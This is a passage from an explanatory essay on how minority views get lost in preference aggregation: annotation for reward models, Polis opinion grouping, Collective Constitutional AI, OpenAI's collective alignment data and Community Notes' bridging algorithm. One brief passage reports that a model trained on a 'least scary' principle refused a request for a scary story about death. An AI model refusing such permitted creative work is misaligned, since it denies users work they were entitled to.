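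Annotators' assignments must overlap because a developer can fairly compare annotators, or demographic groups, only on items they have in common. Random assignment also makes it less likely that people who share a preference see different material from everyone else.

Annotators also need more than a forced choice between two responses. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same", participants chose it in 148 of 821 judgments. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single "skip" button records only how many people declined to choose, so separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would preserve more information. Annotators could also mark every response they find acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* warns that the usual method reduces several acceptable responses to one training target.

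Even repeat ratings won't show why a disagreement lasts. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will rate consistently, and a clustering algorithm may put them in different groups although they want the same things from a chatbot. To find out, the developer has to ask them how they understood the question.

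## What do the opinion groups in public consultations leave out?

A consultation on Polis starts with a few statements from the convener, the person or body running it, and participants add more. The software shows participants one statement at a time, and they can choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass".

A view can be lost before the software sorts participants into opinion groups, because conveners remove statements and the software determines who sees the rest. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Lodewijk Gelauff studied these steps using the source code of Polis and the voting records of 119 consultations.

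### Removing statements

Suppose a participant named Mei joins a city's consultation about its buses. She votes on 25 of the 100 statements and writes one of her own, about wheelchair ramps that often jam.

Other participants may never see a statement that someone submits. About half of the consultations in Gelauff's study used strict moderation, which hides each new statement until the convener approves it. In the rest, new statements appeared at once, but conveners could remove them later. Polis doesn't tell authors what happened to their statements.

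Gelauff could classify 112 consultations by how many statements participants got through. Participants in these consultations wrote 37,366 statements, and conveners rejected 45 per cent of them. That figure mostly reflects a few very large consultations. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in consultations where most people could vote on nearly everything available, and 30 per cent in those with too many statements to finish.

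Rejecting a statement also cancels the votes on it, so they don't affect the groups. Gelauff counted about 161,000 such votes, excluding those people cast on their own statements.

Conveners don't seem to have rejected statements mainly because people opposed them. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had at least ten votes with other statements from the same consultation that had as many. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, but mostly because more voters passed on them, which suggests that many were unclear or off topic. The comparison can't cover statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted, when suppressing a view would be easiest. Polis's developers acknowledge this risk. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) says the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

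### Choosing who sees each statement

If the convener approves Mei's statement, the software shows it to other participants with a probability proportional to its priority:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]².

S is the number of responses so far, a is (agreements + 1) / (S + 2), and p is (passes + 1) / (S + 2). E is the statement's distance from the centre of a map that the software draws from everyone's votes. The last term gives new statements a boost that fades as responses arrive.

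This formula favours agreement. After ten responses, a is 11/12 for a statement that everyone agreed with and 1/12 for one that everyone disagreed with. If E is the same for both, the first has 11² = 121 times the priority of the second. After 30 responses the ratio is 31² = 961. Even a statement with eight agreements and two disagreements has nine times the priority of one with those numbers reversed.

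Early passes lower a statement's priority even more. Most bus passengers have never used a wheelchair ramp, so they may well pass on Mei's statement. If the first five people pass, its priority is 1/1,296 of what it would have been if all five had agreed, again with the same E. *Comment Routing*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis, explains that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear or irrelevant. It also mentions a debate about whether people pass on experts' statements because the language is technical. People could also pass on statements about experiences that few of them share.

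E partly offsets the preference for agreement by raising the priority of statements that separate people on the map. But the map has only two axes, so E does little for a minority that differs from everyone else in some other direction.

These rules didn't apply until January 2018, and all statements had equal priority before then. A bug had much the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 82 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff suggests comparing consultations held during the bug with others to find out how much of this tilt towards agreement is due to the formula. Participants may also prefer to write statements that others will agree with.

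People who take part early can't vote on later statements unless they come back, and Gelauff could identify only 8.5 per cent who did. In consultations with too many statements to finish, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of those available.

### Filling in missing votes

The software records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Mei didn't vote on 75 of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote of the people who did. If 80 people agreed with a statement and 20 disagreed, Mei gets 0.6, even if she would have disagreed. These filled-in votes affect which group the software puts her in, but they don't count towards a statement's approval rate.

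Principal component analysis then reduces Mei's 100 values to a position on the two-dimensional map. It measures people's votes relative to the average, so every filled gap puts her in the middle on that statement, and people who cast few votes tend to land near the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by

√(number of statements / number the person voted on).

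For Mei, the correction is √(100/25) = 2. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". The correction assumes that the statements a person saw are typical. But the priority formula tends to show divisive statements first, so the correction can place people too far from the centre.

Missing votes also make groups harder to detect. Suppose two equal blocs disagree on every statement, and each participant votes on a random 15 per cent of them. With complete votes, the difference between the blocs would account for all of the variance. After the software fills in the missing votes, that difference accounts for only 15 per cent, because members of the same bloc now differ in which of their votes are real and which are filled in. The effect is greatest for small groups, which add little variance even with complete votes.

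In the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, the first axis of the map separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22 per cent of the variance. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2 per cent. The map therefore left out about 72 per cent of the variance, though some of that came from gaps in the votes rather than differences of opinion.

### People with too few votes

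If Mei had left after six votes, the software probably wouldn't have put her in a group. It generally leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on every available statement, with an exception for very small consultations. Small and colleagues introduced the minimum to stop people with few votes from clumping at the centre of the map, and describe the number as somewhat arbitrary.

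The seven-vote minimum may exclude many people. Among about 113,000 participants in Gelauff's data, a quarter cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few returned. Some will have voted on every available statement, so the excluded share is probably below a quarter overall, but it could be much higher in some consultations. The Taiwanese consultation attracted close to 2,000 people, of whom 1,238 remained after the organisers removed unsuitable statements and people with fewer than seven votes.

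Polis usually recognises returning participants by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. Someone who casts five votes on a phone and five on a laptop may therefore count as two people, neither of whom has cast the minimum number of votes.

Neither study reports whether people who left early held different views from those who stayed. Their votes are still in the exported data, so a convener could check for a difference by comparing the two groups' answers on the statements both saw.

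### How many groups the software can find

The software applies k-means to the map, first to make up to 100 small clusters and then to combine these into two to five opinion groups. It chooses the number of groups with the best silhouette score, the measure of cluster separation described earlier. A new number must score best four times in a row before the software switches to it, which stops the display from changing constantly as votes arrive.

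The software can't put everyone in a single group, even if opinions vary continuously, and it can't add a sixth group for a small minority. Of the 114 consultations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 (74.6 per cent) had two.

Each calculation starts from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, keeping the same limit of two to five.

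| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 consultations) | Recalculated from final votes (112 consultations) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The recalculated number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 consultations, was higher in 33, and was lower in nine. The comparison shows that a report of "two opinion groups" may depend on the software's history as well as on what people think. It doesn't prove that Polis missed real groups in the 33 consultations where the recalculated number was higher, because Gelauff doesn't consider either number more correct.

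Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis after voting closes. They could then check whether a small group appears under several reasonable methods. But they couldn't reproduce the original groups, because the exported data don't include the earlier results the software worked from.

### How group-aware consensus protects a minority

For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member will agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

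group-aware consensus = Π (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2).

A_g is the number of people in group g who agreed, N_g is the number who voted, and Π means the product over all groups. N_g includes passes, so 60 agreements and 40 passes give the same result as 60 agreements and 40 disagreements. The score is therefore the same whether a group objects, doesn't know or doesn't mind.

The purpose is to stop a large group from outvoting a small one on everything. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small group, united in opposition, can prevent a statement from getting a high score even if every other group supports it unanimously. Suppose a consultation has groups of 800 and 200 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

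| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extend the tram | 95% | 10% | 78% | about 0.10 |
| Repair the bus shelters | 75% | 75% | 75% | about 0.56 |

A simple count ranks the tram first. Group-aware consensus ranks the shelters first, because the smaller group overwhelmingly rejects the tram. The best argument for grouping participants is that it gives 200 people with a strong shared objection special protection from a majority of 800.

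This protection doesn't extend to people who share an objection but are spread across groups. Of the participants, 220 don't support the tram and 250 don't support the shelters. If those 250 share an objection but are split between the two groups, the score counts them as scattered dissenters. The same was true of the 100 objectors in the earlier example, and moving them into their own group lowered the score from 0.81 to zero. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

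The added 1 and 2 in the formula matter when a group has cast few votes. If only three members have voted and all disagree, the group's estimated agreement is 1/5, not zero. If all three agree, it is 4/5, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2. A small group whose members have seen few statements therefore lowers the scores of statements it likes and can't completely block those it dislikes.

### Collective Constitutional AI

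In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. The researchers, from the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used group-aware consensus to select the most widely accepted statements. They turned these into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model.

The sample was meant to represent American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't allow the researchers to include race. The researchers also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy reasons, although they note that this could help check whether marginalised people were adequately represented. The published results therefore can't show whether, for example, most Black participants were overruled on a particular statement.

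Screening also excluded people unless they reported that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Earlier trials without this filter drew more spam. But people who had never discussed AI may still be affected by it, and their concerns may differ.

Participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. Where possible, they reworded statements instead of removing them.

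The seven-vote minimum probably mattered less here than in most consultations. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before they could write their own, and they cast about 38 votes each on average. That was only 14 per cent of the 275 statements, so the software would have had to fill in most of the votes it used to form groups.

It found two groups. The published chart gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to 1,094. That is 92 more than the number of participants, possibly because some people appeared in the data more than once. Until someone explains the difference, these figures aren't a reliable basis for calculating each group's share of participants.

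#### The cut-off

Huang and colleagues included 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. They took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they reached that number. This set the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed.

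With two groups, a statement reaches 0.723 if about 85 per cent of each group agrees. It also passes if one group is unanimous and just over 72 per cent of the other agrees. A rule could therefore enter the constitution even if 15 per cent of each group, or more than a quarter of one group, objected to it.

A different number of groups could have changed which statements passed, but not necessarily how many, because the researchers were selecting a fixed number of ideas. With a third group, statements it disliked would have dropped in the ranking and others would have replaced them.

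#### What failed

The appendix gives examples of statements left out of the constitution. Some had little support overall, including proposals that AI should have emotions, should never give advice or should be "an ordained minister". Another was that AI should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

Two other statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed. One wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other wanted it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot will still face questions on which these statements conflict, and the participants' constitution, which leaves both out, gives it no direct guidance on how to choose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

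The researchers' 21 opening statements included proposals to prioritise marginalised communities, correct historical injustices and respect non-Western perspectives, but none of these is among the final 75 principles. The appendix doesn't give their scores, so it isn't clear whether they were left out because overall support was low or because the groups disagreed.

The last omission affects people who had no vote. Anthropic's existing constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The new one had none, although it included a general principle about accepting people of different races, religions and backgrounds. Huang and colleagues stress that a sample of Americans can't represent other populations.

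Some protections for minorities passed easily because most people supported them. The new constitution included a principle favoring responses that are accessible to people with disabilities, whom the existing one didn't specifically mention. The model trained on it also did better in all nine categories of a social bias test than an otherwise identical model trained on the existing constitution. The process therefore didn't work against minorities in general. But the test measures stereotyping, not whether the people whose statements failed would accept the resulting chatbot.

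People may also accept a principle in the abstract but dislike its effects in practice. The final constitution included a principle to prefer the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. This is a single example, but it shows how voting on general rules can miss objections that people would raise if they saw the results.

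Huang and colleagues also measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, which they interpret as high agreement. If nobody passes, a score of 0.25 means that 87.5 per cent agree and 12.5 per cent disagree. They calculated the score separately for each statement, so it can't show whether the same eighth of participants were repeatedly in the minority.

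### Newer consultations by AI developers

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, in which participants supplied statements and voted on them, and an algorithm searched for consensus. They criticise the assumption that the resulting principles should have consensus behind them.

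One consultation procedure may not suit everyone. One team used a chatbot to moderate discussions with disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South, and found that satisfaction differed between participants who trusted AI and those who didn't. People who distrust AI may be reluctant to join a discussion that a chatbot runs. If they stay out, their views will be missing however the participants are later grouped.

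Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that Polis and similar tools assume a statement is representative if people who are otherwise unlike each other endorse it. They argue that the results should guide further discussion and not be binding. On that view, losing a minority statement does less damage, provided decision-makers don't treat the published list as everything the public wants.

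A later OpenAI exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), dropped the Polis format. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and used the differences to propose changes. *Collective alignment* describes no opinion groups. OpenAI focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

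Participants had to be able to read English, so the samples from the 19 countries don't represent their populations equally well. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals, so a minority had no chance to object at that stage.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released more of the data from this exercise in *CoVal*. Participants had also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset has an average of about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. The researchers write that the shorter version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

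One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full list of participants' requests included one for relevant Islamic context and others to avoid religious commentary. The short list kept the requests for a neutral tone, cited evidence, effects on gender equality and simple analogies, but left out the one for Islamic context.

Dropping the groups also removes the veto that each group has under group-aware consensus. Suppose 80 per cent of participants rate a criterion at 9 and the other 20 per cent rate it at −10. Its average is 5.2, higher than that of a criterion everyone rates at 5. If Polis placed the 20 per cent in their own opinion group and they all voted against the criterion, its group-aware consensus score would be close to zero.

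Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions by having people rank new responses. The full list ordered pairs of responses the same way as the participants' combined ranking 75 per cent of the time, and the short list 76 per cent. This suggests that the short list loses little information about the combined preference. The test can't show whether the short list loses information about minorities, because the combined ranking may already have left them out.

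Language models can also summarise what participants write without first sorting people into groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well such summaries represented minority opinions. It identified these opinions by asking participants whether they thought they held a minority view and, separately, by using an algorithm to find unusual opinions. The summaries represented both kinds less well than other opinions. When the researchers instead picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap was less than a tenth as large, so the small number of minority opinions doesn't explain the result.

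The two methods mostly picked out different opinions. For example, the algorithm flagged a comment that tariffs were good for public discussion because they restarted conversations about race, but the person who wrote it didn't feel part of a minority. A convener who relies on such an algorithm to check a summary may therefore miss many people who feel they are in a minority.

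## What does a bridging algorithm discard?

Polis sorts participants into separate groups, but the bridging algorithm behind Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, places them along a line. Participants write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and rate one another's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Only about one note in ten appears publicly. According to X, this happens if enough participants with different points of view rate the note helpful.

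Raters don't state their politics, so the algorithm uses past ratings to place them on a line according to who usually disagrees with whom. A note may stay hidden because the two sides disagree about it, because few people rated it, or because people disagree in a way the line doesn't capture.

### The terms of the model

*Birdwatch* (2022), whose title was the programme's original name, introduced the model. It is a form of matrix factorisation. Imagine a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, in which most cells are empty because most people rate few notes. Matrix factorisation approximates the table using a few numbers for each row and each column. Community Notes counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

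rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the global level, which is the same for every rating.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously.
- i_n is the note intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. It must reach about 0.40 for the note to appear.
- f_u and f_n are the rater factor and the note factor, which are positions on the line. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

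Suppose 100 people rate two notes, A and B. Ninety are on one side, with a factor of 1, and ten are on the other, with a factor of −1. μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. Everyone on the larger side rates note A helpful, and everyone on the smaller side rates it not helpful. Note B also gets 90 helpful ratings, but from 81 people on the larger side and nine on the smaller.

To match note A's ratings, the model needs i_n + f_n = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the larger side and i_n − f_n = 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for the smaller. Solving these gives an intercept i_n of 0.3 and a factor f_n of 0.5, so note A stays hidden. Both sides give note B an average rating of 0.9, so its intercept is 0.7, its factor is zero, and it appears.

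In this example, the note intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' averages, minus the baseline of 0.2, regardless of how many raters each side has. Ten people who form their own side can therefore block a note that 90 people support, much as a small opinion group can in Polis. Note B also has ten objectors, but nine of them are on the larger side, where their objections have little effect.

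The example leaves out the model's penalty on large values. The algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty on an intercept is therefore five times the penalty on a factor of the same size.

This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If the 90 people on the larger side all rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it, any values that satisfy i_n + f_n = 0.8 predict the ratings perfectly. Putting all the support in the intercept would give a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096. The smallest possible penalty is only 0.016, at i_n = 0.13 and f_n = 0.67. The algorithm therefore attributes most of the support to a shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) points out that one more supportive rating from a note's own side can even lower its intercept.

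### Disagreement the line can't show

People who agree about politics may still disagree about which institutions to trust. Suppose half the people on each political side trust public health agencies, and a note cites one of these agencies. Everyone who trusts them rates the note helpful, and everyone else rates it not helpful. Each side's average rating is 0.5, so with the same baseline of 0.2, the note intercept is 0.3 and the note factor is zero.

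A note that everyone finds "somewhat helpful" would get exactly the same numbers. If the line represents only politics, the model can't distinguish whether half the raters support a note strongly or all of them support it mildly. The people who trust the agencies are spread across both sides, so neither side's average represents them.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether raters divide along more than one axis. They refitted the core model with two factors for each rater and note instead of one, using 212.9 million public ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes. The other models X uses for particular topics, regions and languages also have a single axis each.

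To find out how many axes were useful, the researchers withheld 2 per cent of the ratings and measured how well different models predicted them. They ran the full comparison on a later, smaller public file of 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the earlier one.

| Number of axes | Typical error on withheld ratings (scale of 0 to 1) | Reduction in error from the last axis added |
|---:|---:|---:|
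| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.3% |

The second axis clearly improved the predictions, but the third made almost no difference. The researchers had compared models with up to two axes on the larger file before X replaced it, and in that comparison the second axis reduced the error by 5 per cent.

They also ran a permutation test, shuffling the ratings among the same pairs of raters and notes. A two-axis model fitted to the shuffled data predicted withheld ratings no better than a model with no axes, yet its two axes split the variance in the note factors equally. So the second axis's 42.6 per cent share of this variance in the real data would have proved nothing without the test on withheld ratings.

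An axis might also reflect a note's subject rather than the rater's outlook. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position on two axes from eight other topics. They then used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes on the axes, and predicted the other half. The second axis reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis did. When they shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the improvement disappeared. A rater's second position, learned from other topics, therefore helps predict their ratings on these two beyond what the first position predicts.

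The meaning of the second axis is less certain. The researchers interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from the second axis's centre. But they didn't measure anyone's trust. The second axis they learned from the other eight topics also had a correlation of only 0.26 with the main model's. Part of the pattern may reflect region or language.

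#### Notes that unite people politically but divide them in other ways

To see what happens to such notes, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that were least divisive on the political axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by how divisive they were on the second axis. X had published 71.5 per cent of the least divisive fifth on that axis and 11.7 per cent of the most divisive fifth. The minimum matters because divisive notes also attract fewer ratings. Without it, the rates were 45.8 and 2.7 per cent.

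Adding a second axis wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because X's rule depends on the intercept, and their intercepts are low whether the model has one axis or two. In the public health example, a second axis would give the note a second factor of 0.5, but its intercept would still be 0.3. Some of the notes may also be less helpful.

The one-axis model loses information about who supports these notes. It rates them as slightly polarised and not very helpful, while the two-axis model shows that people at one end of the second axis find them helpful. X would still have to decide how to use this information. If it required agreement across both axes, it would publish fewer notes than now. If agreement across either axis were enough, it would publish more, including some that almost everyone who distrusts institutions rejects.

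Two axes may still miss a division that matters only to a small minority. Adding a third axis hardly reduced the average error, but that average covers millions of ratings, so such a division would hardly affect it. The busiest 10 per cent of raters also supplied 61.5 per cent of all ratings, so their disagreements strongly influence which axes the model finds.

### Notes with too few ratings

Even a note that both sides like needs a certain number of ratings. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on intercepts now has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings, each exactly at the rater's baseline, to every note:

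i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97).

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r̄ is the average amount left after subtracting μ, i_u and the factor product from each rating. With a baseline of 0.2, a note that everyone on both sides rates helpful has an r̄ of 0.8. Eight such ratings, four from each side, give an intercept of 0.38, so the note stays hidden. Ten give 0.42, which is enough for the note to be shown. A note with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to be shown.

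A mildly positive rating can also lower a note's score. "Somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5, which is 0.3 above the rater's baseline of 0.2. Because 0.3 is less than the 0.40 threshold, the rating can push a note that barely qualifies back below it.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 hidden notes that passed all the core model's other tests. About a third of them (178,783) would eventually reach 0.40 if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because they stop being rated. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 per cent had received no further ratings from eligible raters after their first day. A note on a subject that interests few people can therefore fail even if hardly anyone objects to it.

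Some hidden notes seem to be about as good as ones that X publishes. Laprevotte designed a rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks people to rate notes chosen at random. Of these ratings, 85.8 per cent were positive for the added notes, 86.5 per cent for notes that X published but the new rule didn't, and about 91 per cent for all the notes X published.

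But requiring many ratings also makes manipulation harder. In a simulated attack, five established accounts could get 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted published with the new rule added to X's system, compared with 4.0 per cent under X's system alone.

#### Languages with few raters

A small language community may have too few raters to get its notes published. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and that X published a smaller share of them. To test whether the number of ratings explained this, they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, then recalculated each language's publication rate as if its notes had the same distribution of rating counts as notes worldwide.

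| Language | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| All notes | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Greek | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Hindi | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Arabic | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Korean | 14.19% | 22.83% |
| Japanese | 14.70% | 13.45% |

After the adjustment, only Hindi remained below the worldwide rate among the ten languages studied. The shortage of ratings therefore seems to explain most of the Greek shortfall, and recruiting Greek-speaking raters would probably help more than changing the formula. The adjustment is imperfect because publication itself attracts more ratings. The researchers also identified languages only approximately, by their script or accents.

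Publication rates also leave out the posts that nobody wrote a note about. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. They found 413,950 in English and fewer than 700 in all Indian languages combined, although India is among the countries that post most on X. This may be partly because India joined the programme only in April 2024.

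Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note rated helpful. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it looks, because 34 of the 48 had ten notes or fewer. Even if every note had a one-in-ten chance of being rated helpful, a language with ten notes would have a 35 per cent chance of having none published. Whatever the cause, readers of those 42 languages see no corrections in their own language.

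### Do minority raters conform?

A minority view can also disappear before the algorithm runs, if the people who hold it stop expressing it. In September 2022, the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when someone's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New participants need a minimum score before they can write notes.

In a model by Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, each person's rating is a compromise between their own opinion and the result they expect:

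rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result.

If someone privately rates a note at 0.9, expects the group to settle on 0.2, and weights their own opinion at 0.6 and the group's at 0.4, they report 0.62. An algorithm that receives only the 0.62 can't recover the 0.9. The researchers assume that people give their own opinion less weight on controversial notes, so the loss is greatest where opinions differ most.

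The share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6 per cent before 1 October 2022 to 36.2 per cent after it, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings predicted from their positions fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with other raters.

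Conformity would produce these changes, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that Rating Impact caused them. The programme relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, as the paper acknowledges. Stewart and colleagues record that notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, which may have changed who took part and how they behaved.

The positions are also relative. If many new people join, the axis can change, and someone may appear to move towards the centre while rating exactly as before. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing early participants with newcomers, and found that the early ones had moved further. But everyone they compared was subject to the new score, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the score. A stronger test would have introduced the score to a random selection of raters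 first.

The researchers suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable from their past behaviour, whether or not they agree with the majority. This would protect someone who consistently dissents along the political axis. But it might not protect someone whose ratings consistently depend on how much they trust institutions, because those ratings would look erratic in a model with only a political axis.

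### Less polarised, or more cautious?

Movement towards the centre may be good. Until the end of February 2022, the programme used a form of majority rule that required at least 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be positive. Notes A and B, with 90 per cent each, would both have appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before bridging replaced this rule with the seven months after.

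Raters' positions became less clearly divided into two camps after the change, including among people who took part in both periods. The network of who rated whose notes positively or negatively also split less neatly into two opposing groups. Its score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect split. The share of relationships that were negative rose from 32 to 39 per cent, but these followed the division between the two groups less closely.

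This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weakness. Bertani and colleagues suggest that people trying to earn Rating Impact may have caused the rise in negative ratings, but the programme introduced that score only in the last month of their data. They also asked outside judges to assess 160 notes. The judges scored the later notes higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

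Bertani and colleagues interpret the movement they found as a decline in partisanship, while Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar movement a few months later as conformity. Ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right, because someone who has become more open-minded and someone who is guessing what the majority will say may give identical ratings. X could learn more by asking some people for private ratings that don't affect their score and comparing these with their public ones.

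### What bridging is meant to withhold

Bridging algorithms are supposed to hide items that only one side supports. Meta's *Community Notes*, which describes a similar programme on the company's own networks, says that notes won't appear without enough agreement among people who have disagreed before. Everyone who sees a post also sees the note under it, presented as added context. If one side's support were enough, whichever side recruited more raters could attach its opinions to its opponents' posts. This argument for hiding one-sided items is weaker for a consultation, where a proportional rule can give several viewpoints a place on the same list.

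ISD, a research organisation that studies online extremism and disinformation, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, but that the features behind this trust make the system less effective on harmful, high-stakes or polarising content. This fits the publication rates that Andreou and Sirivianos calculated, which were 27.2 per cent for notes about scams, 7.4 per cent for elections and 6.7 per cent for immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 13 countries and also concluded, in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, that the design leaves polarising content under-moderated.

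Agreement may also break down once a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about health or politics lost it more often. After a note appeared, people with views similar to the author's gave it more positive ratings, and people with opposing views gave it more negative ones. Some of the notes that lost their status may have deserved to, but the pattern suggests that opponents' reactions to the display were partly responsible.

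#### Contested claims and reports of harm

Withholding a note is easiest to defend when people know the relevant facts but disagree about what they mean. For example, a note might argue that a post about immigration is misleading because it ignores the economic benefits. If one side finds the note helpful and the other finds it partisan, publishing it would mean taking a side.

The algorithm treats a factual correction the same way if people rate it along party lines. In June 2026, posts on X spread a false claim that an update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people wrote fifty notes to correct it and none appeared. Anyone could have checked the claim against the vote count, so the disagreement among raters wasn't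 a good reason to doubt the correction.

Most raters may be unable to judge a minority's report of harm. Suppose a note explains that a phrase in a post is a coded threat against a small ethnic group, and only members of the group recognise the phrase. If other raters mark the note "not helpful", its intercept will be low, as it would be for a note they had understood and rejected. If they leave it unrated, it may never get enough ratings, and the model would treat it like a note nobody cared about.

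The three possible ratings don't include an "I can't tell" option, which would help separate ignorance from disagreement. Even with that option, a rule that requires broad agreement would keep the note hidden until enough people outside the group had learned what the phrase meant. A platform that wants to act sooner needs a separate way to check such reports, for example by asking people who know the language or community.

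## Which harms are most likely to be hidden?

A report of a coded threat is a warning, so someone may get hurt if a system overrules it, whereas a person whose taste in summaries is overruled just gets a summary they like less. The people at risk may be few, may know something that others don't, and may each lose far more than anyone else gains.

### Votes don't record stakes

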